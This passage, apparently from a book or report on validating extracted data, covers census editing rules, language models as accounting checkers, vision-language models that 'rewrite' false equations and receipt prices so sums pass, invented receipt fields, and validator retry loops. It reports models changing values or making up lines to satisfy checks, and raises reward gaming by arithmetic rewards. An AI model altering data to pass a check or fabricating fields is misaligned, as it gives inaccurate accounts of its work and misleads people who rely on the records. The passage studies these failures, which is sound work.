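For the 2000 census, when someone reported a spouse of the same sex, the Bureau left the sex alone and changed "spouse" to "unmarried partner". It still didn't accept the answer as given, because a 1996 law, the Defense of Marriage Act, told federal agencies to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman. But it reasoned that people had probably chosen "spouse" deliberately, and that turning partners into siblings would destroy what they meant. *Unbinding the Ties*, a Bureau study of data from a rehearsal for the 2000 census, found that the new rule merged unlike groups of couples. Those who said they were married were much more likely to have children at home than those who said they were unmarried partners.

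The new rule also misclassified some married couples in which one spouse had ticked the wrong box for sex. In 1990 the software usually corrected the error, but in 2000 it recorded the couple as same-sex unmarried partners. The census counted 54.5 million married couples and 594,391 same-sex couples in 2000, so a wrong box in one of every 1,000 marriages would account for about 54,500 same-sex couples, or 9% of the same-sex total.

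Some of the reassigned couples really were same-sex couples. In another Bureau survey, interviewers asked a question to confirm any report of a same-sex spouse. That survey estimated about 660,000 same-sex couples, close to the estimate from the census's own sample of longer questionnaires. O'Connell and Gooding take this as evidence that many of the couples were real, but the evidence is partial because only 40% to 50% of the survey's responses came from interviews.

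After the 2010 census, the Bureau estimated the size of this side effect. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Same-Sex Married Couples* (2011) gives the original counts and the ones it came to prefer:

| Same-sex couples in 2010 | Original | Revised | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Married | 349,377 | 131,729 | 62% |
| Unmarried | 552,620 | 514,735 | 7% |
| All | 901,997 | 646,464 | 28% |

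The Bureau traced the problem to the form that census takers used at the door, on which the wrong sex was probably marked for a small percentage of people. It revised the counts using the sex that people with the same first name usually report. The count of married same-sex couples shrank most because married couples of different sexes are by far the largest group in which such mistakes could occur. The 217,648 couples removed from it equal only 0.4% of the married couples counted in 2000. Even the revised figure is probably too high, as Pew Research Center (2011) reported, because by one estimate only about 80,000 same-sex couples were legally married. However, some couples without a legal marriage may have called themselves married.

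First names helped because they came from a different answer on the form, but a strict rule based on names would also have done harm. For each state, the Bureau had worked out how often people with a given name were recorded as male. O'Connell and Gooding calculated what would have happened in 2000 if the software had changed a person's sex whenever it strongly disagreed with the name. Using data from a trial census in Queens, New York, they assumed that this would turn 1% to 2% of couples recorded as a man and a woman into same-sex couples. The number of same-sex couples would then have risen from about 0.6 million to between 1.1 and 1.6 million. Some of the changes might have been right, but many would have been wrong, because scanners misread handwritten names and a name can be male in one culture and female in another.

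Kreider and Lofquist later checked people's reported sex against Social Security records, which don't depend on the census form. The U.S. Census Bureau has since stopped changing the answers. According to the Bureau's *The Evolution of Data Collection for Same-Sex Married Couple Households*, its yearly household survey has published data on same-sex spouses since 2013, and the census did so in 2020.

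The 1990 rule built an assumption about marriage into the software as if it would always be true. A rule that lists the legal tax rates likewise assumes that those rates won't change. When a government introduces a new rate, every correct invoice that uses it fails the check.

### Language models as checkers

A fixed rule can flag an unusual record that a person would see makes sense. Like people, language models can take context into account, so a company might hope that they would raise fewer false alarms than rules do. Panda tested this on the accounts of large American companies, with 43 correct sets and 62 in which one number had been altered. Each model received the same checklist of accounting relationships and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. The table also shows results for the program that checked 15 fixed relationships.

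| Checker | Errors found, of 62 | Correct accounts flagged, of 43 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 43 |

Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct accounts. The seven in the last row flagged every account, so their flags did not help separate faulty accounts from correct ones. Their hit rate was 59%, the share of faulty accounts in the test. On the 1,000 records from the earlier example, a checker that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero and a hit rate of 2%, and the company would have to review every record by hand.

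The models' arithmetic was mostly right. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between numbers. The test used simplified accounts that left out some lines. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts didn't list the other $16.8 billion of assets. Panda's larger set of fixed rules had flagged every correct set of accounts because some of the rules likewise required a partial list to add up to a full total.

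The instructions probably made this worse, because the checklist gave simplified formulas for the subtotals. Panda also wrote a version with an instruction not to assume the visible lines are complete, but the published comparison doesn't use it. The results cover only one plausible set of instructions, and better instructions might change the ranking. One of the seven models, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged everything under two other sets of instructions.

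Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs correcting, because many of the altered numbers had decimals, such as 534.66 in a column of whole millions, and some of the model's explanations mentioned them. When Panda rounded the altered numbers to match the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 found 49 of the 62 errors (79.0%), compared with 32 for the fixed rules, and still raised no false alarms. But with only 43 correct sets of accounts, that result is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 8.2%. On 980 correct records, that would mean up to 80 false alarms, compared with 45 from the rules in the earlier example.

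A company that wants to use a model as a checker should therefore test it on many records that it knows are correct. The seven models that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on a test with only faulty records.

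## Models that read what they expect

A sum check catches a misread digit because a wrong number usually breaks the sum. Zhou and Snyder's formula for how rarely errors cancel assumes that each mistake is independent of the others. This is nearly true of software that recognises one character at a time. A language model, however, has also learned that 5 × 15.10 is 75.50 and that the lines of an invoice add up to its total, and this can influence what it reads. If it misreads a number as one that satisfies the rule, the rule can't catch the error.

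*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* recommends sum checks because they "test the answer against arithmetic and logic rather than against plausibility". But for a model that has learned arithmetic, the number that adds up is usually also the most plausible.

Suppose a student writes 37 × 9 = 533, when the correct product is 333. If a model misreads the 5 as an 8 and returns 833, the equation is still false, so an arithmetic check flags it. If the model returns 333, the check passes. The model may have misread the 5 as a similar-looking 3, or it may have predicted the product from 37 × 9 instead of reading it.

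Rewriting means that a model reports what it expects to find on the page instead of what is there. You can't tell from a single answer of 333 whether the model rewrote the number or misread a digit. Across thousands of answers, random misreadings should produce the correct product only as often as the model confuses those two digits elsewhere, so a higher rate points to rewriting.

### False equations in real handwriting

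Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, built a test on this comparison. They assembled equations from pen strokes recorded for handwriting-recognition competitions, so they knew what every digit was. Each false equation differed from a true one by 1, 2 or 3 in a single digit. Ten open vision-language models, with 4 to 38 billion parameters, transcribed each image three times.

To estimate how many false equations would become true by chance, they replaced the operator with a handwritten triangle, which left the digits without any arithmetic meaning. From each model's readings of these images they worked out C(w, t), the probability that it reads a written w as a t. When a model misreads a false equation, the chance that it arrives at exactly the true one is

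q = ∏ C(wᵢ, tᵢ) / (1 − ∏ C(wᵢ, wᵢ))

where wᵢ is a written digit and tᵢ is the digit in the same place in the true equation. The top of the fraction is the chance of reading the changed digit as its true counterpart and all the others correctly. The bottom is the chance of misreading at least one digit.

For example, suppose a model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and reads a 5 as a 3 in 0.4% of cases. For 37 × 9 = 533, which has six digits, the probability of misreading only the 5, as a 3, is 0.0038, and the probability of misreading at least one digit is 0.0585. Dividing the first by the second gives a q of 6.5%, so about one in 15 of the model's misreadings of this equation should produce 333 by accident. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama added up q over all the misreadings to get the expected number of false equations that become true, and compared it with the actual number.

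The main test used 300 false equations, so each model produced 900 readings:

| Model | False equations read as true | Expected by chance | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten open models together | 431 of 9,000 | 42.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (highest ratio of the ten) | 72 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (lowest ratio of the ten) | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
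| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

A model counted as rewriting only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its ratio was above 2. All ten open models except GLM-4.6V-Flash met that standard. In a separate test with 400 false equations, rewritten answers made up 1.0% to 10.4% of readings, depending on the model.

GPT-6 Luna also met the standard, although it often failed to return a recognisable equation. Claude Opus 5.5 met it narrowly, with an interval from 2.1 to 28. GPT-6.1 Sol made too few mistakes for a conclusive test, and its interval of 0.8 to 7.5 is consistent with either no rewriting or a good deal of it. Only about 1 in 90 of Sol's readings of false equations came out true, and about 1 in 80 of Opus's. Better models therefore turn false equations into true ones less often, but they can still do so far more often than expected by chance.

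Kawakatsu and Ishiyama adopted this measure after a simpler one failed to show the effect. That change alone would be a reason to doubt the result, but they then fixed the rule for success, generated 300 new pairs of equations and ran the main test on those.

They also tested four specialist programs that had learned to read handwritten mathematics without large-scale training on language. These turned 3 of 1,600 false equations into true ones, against 1.5 expected by chance. The two researchers also read 60 false equations without knowing which were false. One copied 53 as written and the other copied 57, and none of their mistakes produced the true equation.

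### The same digit in two equations

Poor handwriting could explain part of the result, if the models used arithmetic only to settle digits they couldn't read. To test this, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama placed the same image of a digit at the end of two equations, one where the written digit was correct and one where a different digit would have been. All ten open models wrote that different digit more often in the second equation than in the first, by 2.1 to 29.1 percentage points.

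When the researchers asked only for the last digit, the gap shrank to between 0 and 4.4 points. They also asked for the digit and the whole equation in the same reply. In up to 13.7% of these replies, the model first named the written digit correctly, then replaced it with the arithmetically correct one in the equation.

When the models had to copy the same false equations from typed text instead of an image, none corrected more than 0.7% of them.

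Rewriting seems to depend on what the model has already written. The researchers blocked two models from using the operands (the 37 and the 9) when writing the result. In equations designed to provoke rewriting, the share of rewritten answers then fell from 29.7% to 7.0% in one model and from 20.7% to 2.7% in the other.

This matters for invoices because a model usually writes the lines before the subtotal. If it misreads the second line as 5 × 15.70 = 78.50, the lines add up to 246.50, and the same tendency could lead it to write that number instead of the printed 243.50. The experiments didn't test this case directly. If it happens, one misreading makes a matching one more likely, and the theory behind the sum check no longer holds.

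Results were similar when the equations were laid out more like an invoice, with the numbers stacked above a line and the result below it. Seven of the ten models met the standard. But the models showed no such tendency with inequalities that a single changed digit had made false. An equation has only one correct result that a model could substitute, while many numbers satisfy an inequality. A rule that the invoice date must come before the due date is therefore probably less affected by this kind of rewriting than a balance rule.

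### Receipts that have to add up

Receipts also give a model a total to match. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) introduced ReceiptBench, a collection of 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills with 19 fields each. They examined the errors of Google's Gemini-3-Pro and of a smaller model they had trained. Sometimes the models changed an item's price or invented a "Tax" line so that the items added up to the total. When no total was visible, the models added up the lines and reported the result as if they had read it.

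Wang and colleagues found this especially in Gemini, but they don't report how often it happened. They did count invented values more broadly, finding 516 from Gemini and 248 from their own model on the test set. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini often made up a plausible one. It also guessed London as the place of purchase from a pound sign.

They then trained their models further with a reward for good answers, which they describe as an arithmetic reward that enforces consistency. Such a reward may not help if a model earns it whenever the lines add up to the total, because the model can then earn it by changing a price instead of reading the price correctly. Asking a model to retry a record that failed a sum check can create the same incentive.

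Wang and colleagues' formula compares each field with a reference answer and averages the scores. The penalty for filling in a field that should be blank is 0.5, and the reward for leaving it blank is 0.3. In the larger of their Qwen models, training with this formula cut false line items by 20%, from 2,079 to 1,664, but the overall score for line items fell from 0.646 to 0.637.

Training on the reference answers may still lead a model to expect line items to add up to the total. Wang and colleagues ran scripts to check that the line items in these answers did, so the collection probably contains few receipts with a real addition error. Testing on it therefore can't show how a model handles such errors. Hemmer and colleagues trained models on records that had passed an arithmetic check, which has a similar weakness because a record rewritten to add up also passes.

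### An addition error on the sample invoice

Suppose the supplier of the sample invoice adds up the three lines wrongly and prints a subtotal of 253.50 instead of 243.50. The tax and total, calculated from the wrong subtotal, are 50.70 and 304.20. The customer owes 292.20, so the printed total is 12.00 too high. The table compares a faithful record with three ways a model could make the sums agree.

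| | Faithful record | Third line changed | Line invented | Totals changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third line | 2 × 24.00 = 48.00 | 2 × 29.00 = 58.00 | 2 × 24.00 = 48.00 | 2 × 24.00 = 48.00 |
| Extra line | None | None | Delivery, 10.00 | None |
| Subtotal | 253.50 | 253.50 | 253.50 | 243.50 |
| Tax | 50.70 | 50.70 | 50.70 | 48.70 |
| Total | 304.20 | 304.20 | 304.20 | 292.20 |
| Equations that fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

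If the model copies the invoice faithfully, the subtotal check fails, a reviewer looks at the page, and the company asks the supplier for a corrected invoice. If the model changes just two digits in the third line, the check passes and the company pays the extra 12.00. The same happens if the model invents a delivery charge. If the model changes the totals, the company pays the right amount but won't know why the supplier later asks for another 12.00.

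In each of the three altered records, the supplier's error has become a silent extraction error. A system like Gosmar and Zenezini's, which treats amounts as nearly certain when the sums agree, could also let these records skip review.

Because the fields depend on each other, the checks can catch some of these changes. If the model changes only the subtotal to 243.50, the lines add up to it, but the tax of 50.70 is no longer 20% of it. The checks are more likely to miss a change that hides an error in the last addition. If the supplier gets the subtotal and tax right but prints a total of 298.20, the model can change one digit to give 292.20, and every equation holds.

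### Words and names

Models also rewrite text, where few rules could catch the change. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) took 1,455 ordinary web pages in English, Chinese and Korean and changed about 5% of the characters. They shuffled the letters inside words (so that "standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones, or replaced whole words with random characters. They gave clean images of the altered text to 15 systems, including two traditional character-recognition programs. They left numbers unchanged, so the results don't cover sums.

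Neither the traditional programs nor Gemini-3-Flash restored any of the shuffled English words to the original spelling. olmOCR, a language model specialised in reading documents, misread about 5% of the shuffled words. It restored the original spelling in 58.6% of those errors, or roughly 3% of all the shuffled words. In a separate test with one highlighted word per page, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of the shuffled words, 6.0% of the words with similar-looking letters and none of the random ones.

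A model has no familiar word to substitute for random characters or a bank account number, so when it misreads an account number, it is probably making an ordinary reading mistake.

The altered words also made the models less accurate on the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on the original pages and 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on the pages with shuffled words.

Rewriting is rarer in ordinary documents, which contain few mistakes to correct. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared nine tools on a 317-page Canadian public report. Gemini Flash 3.5 made four unprompted changes in about 70,000 words. Three tidied the text or changed a spelling, and the fourth turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". Other tools made worse changes. Mistral's service turned the village of Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five of its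 runs, and a system that uses Claude to edit its text changed Highway 4 to Highway 2 in one of its five runs. The traditional program, ABBYY FineReader, kept the report's typing errors, and its own errors were mostly in accents.

A misspelt word is easy for a reader to notice, but a plausible misreading such as "Highway 2" looks fine to anyone without the original. Names are a particular risk in archives. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators use these records to identify victims. Language models swapped people's names and countries for others, usually where the print was clear, and added names to lists. They also filled unreadable areas with plausible words, despite instructions to mark them as illegible.

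### Where context helps

The same tests show why organisations use these models. In Gardella and colleagues' comparison, the best language model got a median of 1.72% of characters wrong per page, against 5.74% for the best traditional program. The pages were black-and-white scans of microfilm with heavy noise and missing strokes, and a language model can often work out a damaged word from the rest of the sentence. The averages were much closer, at 11.17% for the language model and 10.23% for the traditional program, because the language model failed badly on a few pages.

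Arithmetic can help in the same way. If a smudge hides one digit of a line amount, a model that uses the total to fill it in will usually be right, because most invoices add up. In Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's main test, Claude Opus 5.5 copied 94.3% of the true equations exactly but only 83.4% of the false ones. Rewriting accounts for 1.2 points of that gap. Some of the rest is probably there because the arithmetic helped the model read the true equations.

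Rewriting also affects only a small share of readings, because it requires an error on the page. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 invoices contain an addition error. At the rates in the test with 400 false equations, rewriting would hide between 10 and 104 of these errors, and the sum check could still catch the rest. The company would have gained accuracy on the other 99,000 invoices.

The rate may be much higher on real photographs. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also used photographed pages of handwritten solutions in which someone had deliberately put a wrong number after an equals sign. The ten open models wrote the correct number instead in 7% to 32% of readings. At those rates, 70 to 320 of the company's 1,000 addition errors would disappear from the extracted data. The researchers couldn't compare these counts with each model's digit confusions, but the models wrote the correct number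 1,040 times and another wrong number, just as far from the written one, only 3 times. Ordinary misreading therefore can't explain much of this behaviour. *When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (2026) reports the same behaviour in handwritten solutions several lines long and calls it over-correction.

The rates may not apply to printed invoices, which are easier to read than handwriting. Poor scans don't necessarily make rewriting more common. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama degraded their images to look like scans, the number of rewritten equations fell from 431 to 235, and only seven of the ten models met the standard.

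### Remedies and their cost

Hiding the context from a model also removes the help the context provides. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tried several remedies. In the table, a remedy counts as reducing rewriting in a model if it reliably cut the ratio by more than half and the model no longer met the standard. The model counts as keeping its accuracy if the share of true equations it copied exactly fell by no more than 5 percentage points.

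| Remedy | Models tested | Rewriting reduced | Accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An instruction to copy errors as written | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Asking for one symbol at a time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Showing each symbol on its own | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Extra training on true and false equations | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same training, with other expressions mixed in | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Blocking the model's use of the operands | 7 | 0 | 6 |

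Showing each symbol on its own reduced rewriting the most, but it also reduced exact copies of true equations by 24 to 85 points. The instruction had little effect on exact copies and lowered the share of readings with rewritten equations in every model, from 6.8% to zero in Gemma-4-12B but only from 8.0% to 6.2% in Qwen3.5-4B. Other tests of such instructions had similar results. Lee and colleagues found that one reduced the damage from altered words by roughly 30% to 50%, and in the DAISY Consortium's tests, one reduced Gemini's changes to between none and two per run.

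Extra training looks better than the table suggests. Training on equations alone made the three models worse at reading other mathematical expressions, by 14.5 to 23.8 points. When the training also included other expressions, the models got better at reading those too, and rewriting fell from 6.8% to 0.7% of readings in Gemma-4-12B and by more than half in the other two. These results still don't count as successes because success depends on the ratio of rewriting to each model's own misreadings, which also became rarer. A company cares more about how many errors are hidden than about that ratio.

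Letting a model reason before it answers didn't help Qwen3.8-27B, the only model the researchers tested this on. Asking for the result before the operands lowered the ratio by about a third on average, but seven of the ten models still met the standard. A company can try the equivalent on invoices with almost no effort by putting the total before the line items in its schema.

A system can also have separate software read the page, so that the language model only sorts the text into fields. The models copied typed equations almost perfectly, which suggests that this would reduce rewriting. Lee and colleagues compared the two arrangements on product codes in 150 real documents. The median F1 score was 93.5% with separate reading software and 68.6% for models that read the page images directly. The comparison was biased towards separate software, because the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted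 its text, while the models that read the images were small. On badly damaged pages, traditional software would also make ordinary misreadings that language models avoid, but a sum check is good at catching those.

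## Correcting a record until it passes

If a model reads figures that don't add up and changes them so that they do, it hides the error before any rule runs. An error can also be hidden later, when a record fails a rule and a person or program changes it. If the new value comes from a second look at the page, the record has probably improved. But if the new value was chosen only because it satisfies the rule, it is a forced correction, and the record will pass whether or not the value is right.

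### Imputed values always pass

Statistical offices often can't ask a respondent again, so their software fills in missing or rejected answers, a process they call imputation. Ferguson's chapter in the United Nations volume lists the usual methods. If a column lacks its total, the program adds up the parts. For other gaps, it can use an average or a regression, or copy the answer from a similar record. For example, a farm that left out its fuel price gets the price reported by a nearby farm of similar size.

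Systems built on Fellegi and Holt's fewest-changes principle guarantee that every record satisfies every rule after correction, however bad the original data were. Granquist warns that such systems give an office "illusory confidence" in its data.

His evidence came from the World Fertility Survey, a programme of 42 large surveys in developing countries. Pullum and colleagues had compared the raw and corrected files for six of those countries. Correction changed the results of statistical analyses by less than the usual difference between two separate samples. The main exception was fertility rates, which were too low in the raw files, an error they traced to one program. Correction also delayed each country's results by about a year.

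The comparison is limited evidence against automatic systems, because people made these corrections with the questionnaires in front of them, after interviewers and clerks had already fixed many errors. The study also compared the two files only with each other, so it can't show how many of the corrections were right.

Under Statistics Canada's guidelines, an altered record should be closer to the truth than it was before, which is a stricter standard than passing the checks. The guidelines also warn against rules that build a hidden assumption into the data, as the 1990 US census rule about spouses did.

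### Changing answers until the computer accepts them

People can do the same thing by hand. Ferguson describes a program that checks a questionnaire, lists the problems on a screen and prompts a staff member to change an answer or override the flag. It then rechecks the questionnaire, repeating the process until it accepts the questionnaire. Someone in a hurry can clear a flag by changing an answer without finding out whether the original was wrong, which can lead to what de Waal calls creative editing.

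There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, partly because some offices didn't keep the data needed to measure it. Mark Pierzchala explains in the United Nations volume that staff at the US Department of Agriculture corrected questionnaires by hand before anyone typed them in, so the computer files didn't contain the original answers. He proposed that statisticians go back to a sample of the paper forms and rate the corrections as harmful, superfluous or good.

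Some evidence suggests that people would correct the same record differently. Leahey, Entwisle and Einaudi (2003), in *Diversity in Everyday Research Practice*, asked academics in three social sciences about an invented case of inaccurate data and got a wide range of opinions on what to do. According to Development Impact, a World Bank blog, researchers as well as fieldworkers can slant data towards a hypothesis when they correct it, sometimes without realising. A good fieldworker may know things from the interview that aren't on the form, so a correction the form doesn't explain can still be right.

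### How a retry loop works

Many document pipelines automate this routine, with a language model in place of the staff member:

1. The program sends the model a request and a schema.
2. A validator checks the answer. If the answer passes, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, the program adds the answer and the validator's error message to the conversation and asks again.
4. The loop stops when an answer passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

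Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran such a loop with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing up to three retries. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages and company finances in three steps, each with its own schema. Of 2,896 first attempts, 704 failed, and 679 of those (96%) passed on a retry.

That figure measures whether the answers fitted the schema. Verma didn't test whether their contents were correct, before or after the retries. Every retry included the error message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again.

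The most common failure, in 681 of the 1,126 failed attempts, was putting code-block formatting marks around the JSON. The marks didn't affect the contents, and software can remove them without another call to the model. When Verma did this, 327 of the 681 answers passed with their values unchanged. The other 354 also broke another rule, usually a length limit, that the error message hadn't mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the formatting mistake on all 475 of its first attempts. After retries, 451 of these were accepted, and the other 24 still had text that was too long on the final attempt.

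A retry after a pure format error is fairly safe, because the model can fix the format without changing any value. A program can confirm this by comparing the values before and after. Retrying is riskier when the rule restricts the values themselves. In one of Verma's examples, a model had to write an identifier for a building known by its address and returned "888_7th_avenue". This matched the name, but the rule required identifiers to begin with a letter. Similarly, an invoice schema might allow only euros and dollars. If the invoice is in Swiss francs, the correct currency fails every time and a wrong one passes.

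Some of Verma's rules resembled a balance rule. For example, one required a stated count to equal the number of items in a list, and its error message would have given both numbers. But none of the 2,875 attempts checked against these rules broke them, so the 679 successful retries are no evidence about what models do after a failed sum.

### Discarding instead of correcting

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, use retries only for format errors. Their pipeline uses Claude Sonnet 4 to collect data on experimental solar cells from research papers. If an answer doesn't fit the schema, the software resends the request up to three times, adding the earlier errors to it.

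After that, the software removes doubtful values without asking the model to correct them. It searches the paper for each extracted number in several forms, since an efficiency of 21.3% may appear as 21% or 0.213, and deletes any number it can't find. It then uses a formula from physics:

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

The current density is in milliamperes per square centimetre, and the formula assumes standard light. If the calculated efficiency differs from the extracted one by more than 0.2 percentage points, the software discards the record.

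Discarding a failed record avoids a mistake that a correction could hide. Suppose a paper describes two cells, both with a current density of 25.0 and a fill factor of 80%. Cell A has a voltage of 1.10 and an efficiency of 22.0%, and cell B has a voltage of 1.15 and an efficiency of 23.0%. The model records A's materials and efficiency but B's voltage, so the formula gives 23.0% instead of 22.0% and the record fails. If the software then asked for an efficiency that fits, the model could answer 23.0%. The search would find that number in the paper, and the database would list B's measurements under A's materials.

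In the finished database, 99.6% of the extracted records obey the formula, compared with 82.2% of the older records entered by people. The first figure is high because the software discards records that don't obey, so it doesn't measure accuracy. To measure accuracy, Shabih and colleagues checked 20 papers describing 101 cells and found that more than 90% of the values the model returned were right. They don't report the accuracy of the retried answers separately.

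### When the error message contains the answer

After a failed sum, the natural error message includes the number that would pass. Suppose a model misreads the second line of the sample invoice as 5 × 15.70 = 78.50. The message would be that the lines add up to 246.50 but the subtotal is 243.50. Each of these changes would satisfy all six equations:

| What the model changes | New values | Wrong fields left |
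| --- | --- | --- |
| Second line, as printed | 5 × 15.10 = 75.50 | 0 |
| Third line | 2 × 22.50 = 45.00 | 4 |
| First line | 4 × 29.25 = 117.00 | 4 |
| Subtotal, tax and total | 246.50, 49.30 and 295.80 | 5 |

The first three each change two fields, so even the fewest-changes principle can't choose between them. Someone has to look at the page.

Recalculating the totals is the easiest fix to program, but it is usually wrong. If every number in a column is equally likely to be wrong, an error is R times as likely to be in one of the R cells as in the total. Zhou and Snyder could check 51 of their failed Wisconsin columns against official returns. The theory predicted that the total would be wrong in about one of them, and it was wrong in one.

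The closest evidence on what happens when software requires a record to pass a sum check is Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with 16 answers per receipt. Their percentages imply that, for every 100 receipts, the extra answers added about one passing record with every field right and 38 with at least one error. The model never saw an error message, though, so a retry loop that shows it one may do better.

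Retrying can hide errors even when it usually finds the right value. Suppose 30 of 1,000 invoices fail a sum check because of a misreading. Without retries, reviewers check those 30 invoices, which takes about 22 minutes at 45 seconds each. With retries, suppose all 30 pass and 20 of them are now right. The company has fewer wrong records than before the retries, but the remaining ten now pass the check, so nobody knows which invoices are wrong.

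### The illegible cell in Polk County

Filling in a missing value from a total is also a forced correction. In the 1916 returns for Polk County, Iowa, one cell in a column of 76 was illegible. The other 75 added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so the missing number appeared to be 267, but Zhou and Snyder left the cell unread.

Their reason is that the filled value offsets the other errors in the column. If the missing value is v, the errors in the other cells add up to E, and the total is right, the calculation gives v − E. For example, suppose the model read one of the 75 cells as 184 when the page has 134, and the missing number is 317. The other cells add up to 12,304 on the page but 12,354 in the extracted data, so the calculation gives 267. With 267 filled in, the column adds up but has two wrong cells.

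If a missing number is calculated from the column's sum, the column will add up even when other cells are wrong, so the same equation can't also check them.

The effect on the error rate follows from the same formula. Let θ be the probability that a readable cell is wrong. The R − 1 readable cells then contain (R − 1)θ errors on average. The filled cell is wrong unless E is zero, and when errors are rare, the probability that it is wrong is also close to (R − 1)θ. The expected number of wrong cells is therefore about 2(R − 1)θ, nearly double the number among the readable cells alone.

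For the Polk County column, using the rate of 1.1 errors per 1,000 cells from the Wisconsin general elections:

| | Expected wrong cells | Share of cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 readable cells, missing one left blank | 0.083 | 0.11% |
| All 76 cells, missing one filled from the total | 0.16 | 0.21% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and a misread total would make the second row worse. When a complete column of about 47 rows passes a genuine check, the error rate among its cells is at most about 1/38 of the rate without a check. Filling in a value from the total loses that improvement but makes the column appear to have passed.

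At the Wisconsin error rate, 267 still has about a 92% chance of being right. Someone who only needs an estimate could reasonably use it, as long as the file marks it as calculated. Ferguson's chapter treats a missing sum as having only one correct value, but that is true only if all the other numbers are right.

Zhou and Snyder also tried filling missing cells from the neighbouring column, which held the votes for another candidate of the same party. In that volume, the number of columns that added up exactly fell from 771 to 534, because many voters had supported different parties for different offices. None of the 2,224 substituted values reached the published data. The sum check could expose the mistake because the new values hadn't been calculated from the totals. If they had, any column with a single gap would have added up.

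### Corrections that keep the check useful

A failed sum can still help locate the error. In the 1894 returns for Delaware County, Iowa, three columns were short by 38, 3 and 71 votes. Zhou and Snyder found a printed line for Union township with those three figures, which the software had mistaken for a heading. Once they restored the line, ten of the county's 25 columns added up. They withheld the other 15, which still had other problems.

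The size of the gap can also help locate the error. If a single digit is wrong, the gap has only one nonzero digit, as with the 3.00 on the sample invoice. If two digits are swapped, the gap is a multiple of nine. Zhou and Snyder's software uses the gap to list cells worth checking, but the new value has to come from an enlarged image of the page.

A pipeline could follow the same principle by asking the model to read the three line amounts again, without mentioning 243.50. The experiments in the previous section support this: models corrected false equations much less often when the researchers asked only for the last digit. Neither Verma nor Shabih and colleagues compared retries with and without the expected number, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

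If two independent readings of a column disagree, the printed total can help to choose between them. Suppose one has 12 in a cell where the other has 42, and only 42 gives the printed total. Choosing 42 keeps a value that was read from the page, rather than one calculated to fit the total. This works only if each cell has at least one correct reading, the total is right, and only one combination of readings fits. With ten disputed cells there are 1,024 combinations, so a wrong one could fit by chance.

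Zhou and Snyder relied on totals in a similar way when they checked the answer key for their Iowa pages. In two of its 1,616 cells, the print looks more like a different number, but the key uses the number that fits the total. Votes for other candidates in the same townships support that choice. For example, the key has 84 where the print looks like 64, and two other candidates in that township had 84 and 82 votes.

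Pipelines should also keep the first value alongside the correction. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe designs for combining language models with fixed rules, including a loop that limits the number of retries. Their software stores every answer with its date, prompt and model, and records a second attempt as a new entry. It accepts a value based on evidence, such as a quotation found in the source, regardless of the confidence the model reports.

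Zhou and Snyder's project shows what a company loses without the first readings. Its final files don't include them, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the models misread a total or how misread digits were distributed. They did keep a log of 174 investigations into failed columns:

| Outcome | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Two readers confirmed that the book's own sum was wrong | 118 |
| Readers disagreed | 29 |
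| Corrected a cell | 15 |
| Unresolved | 10 |
| Corrected a total | 1 |
| Rejected a correction because the column still failed | 1 |

Even this log has flaws. It lists only one reader for three of the corrected cells, and it records the 118 columns with wrong sums as withheld, although the final files include them with a warning.

Those 118 entries also show why a retry loop needs a way to stop when a record still fails. If the supplier of the sample invoice has printed a subtotal of 253.50, a faithful reading will fail the check every time, and retrying only gives the model more chances to change a number. Once two separate readings agree, the company should keep the failed record and contact the supplier.

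Withholding whatever remains unresolved can exclude many records. In Zhou and Snyder's data, 52 unread cells kept 4,882 records out of the release, or about 94 per cell. Withholding one illegible amount on an invoice usually does a company much less harm, because a person can read the page or ask for a clearer copy, though this may delay payment.

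## Fabricated documents that satisfy the rules

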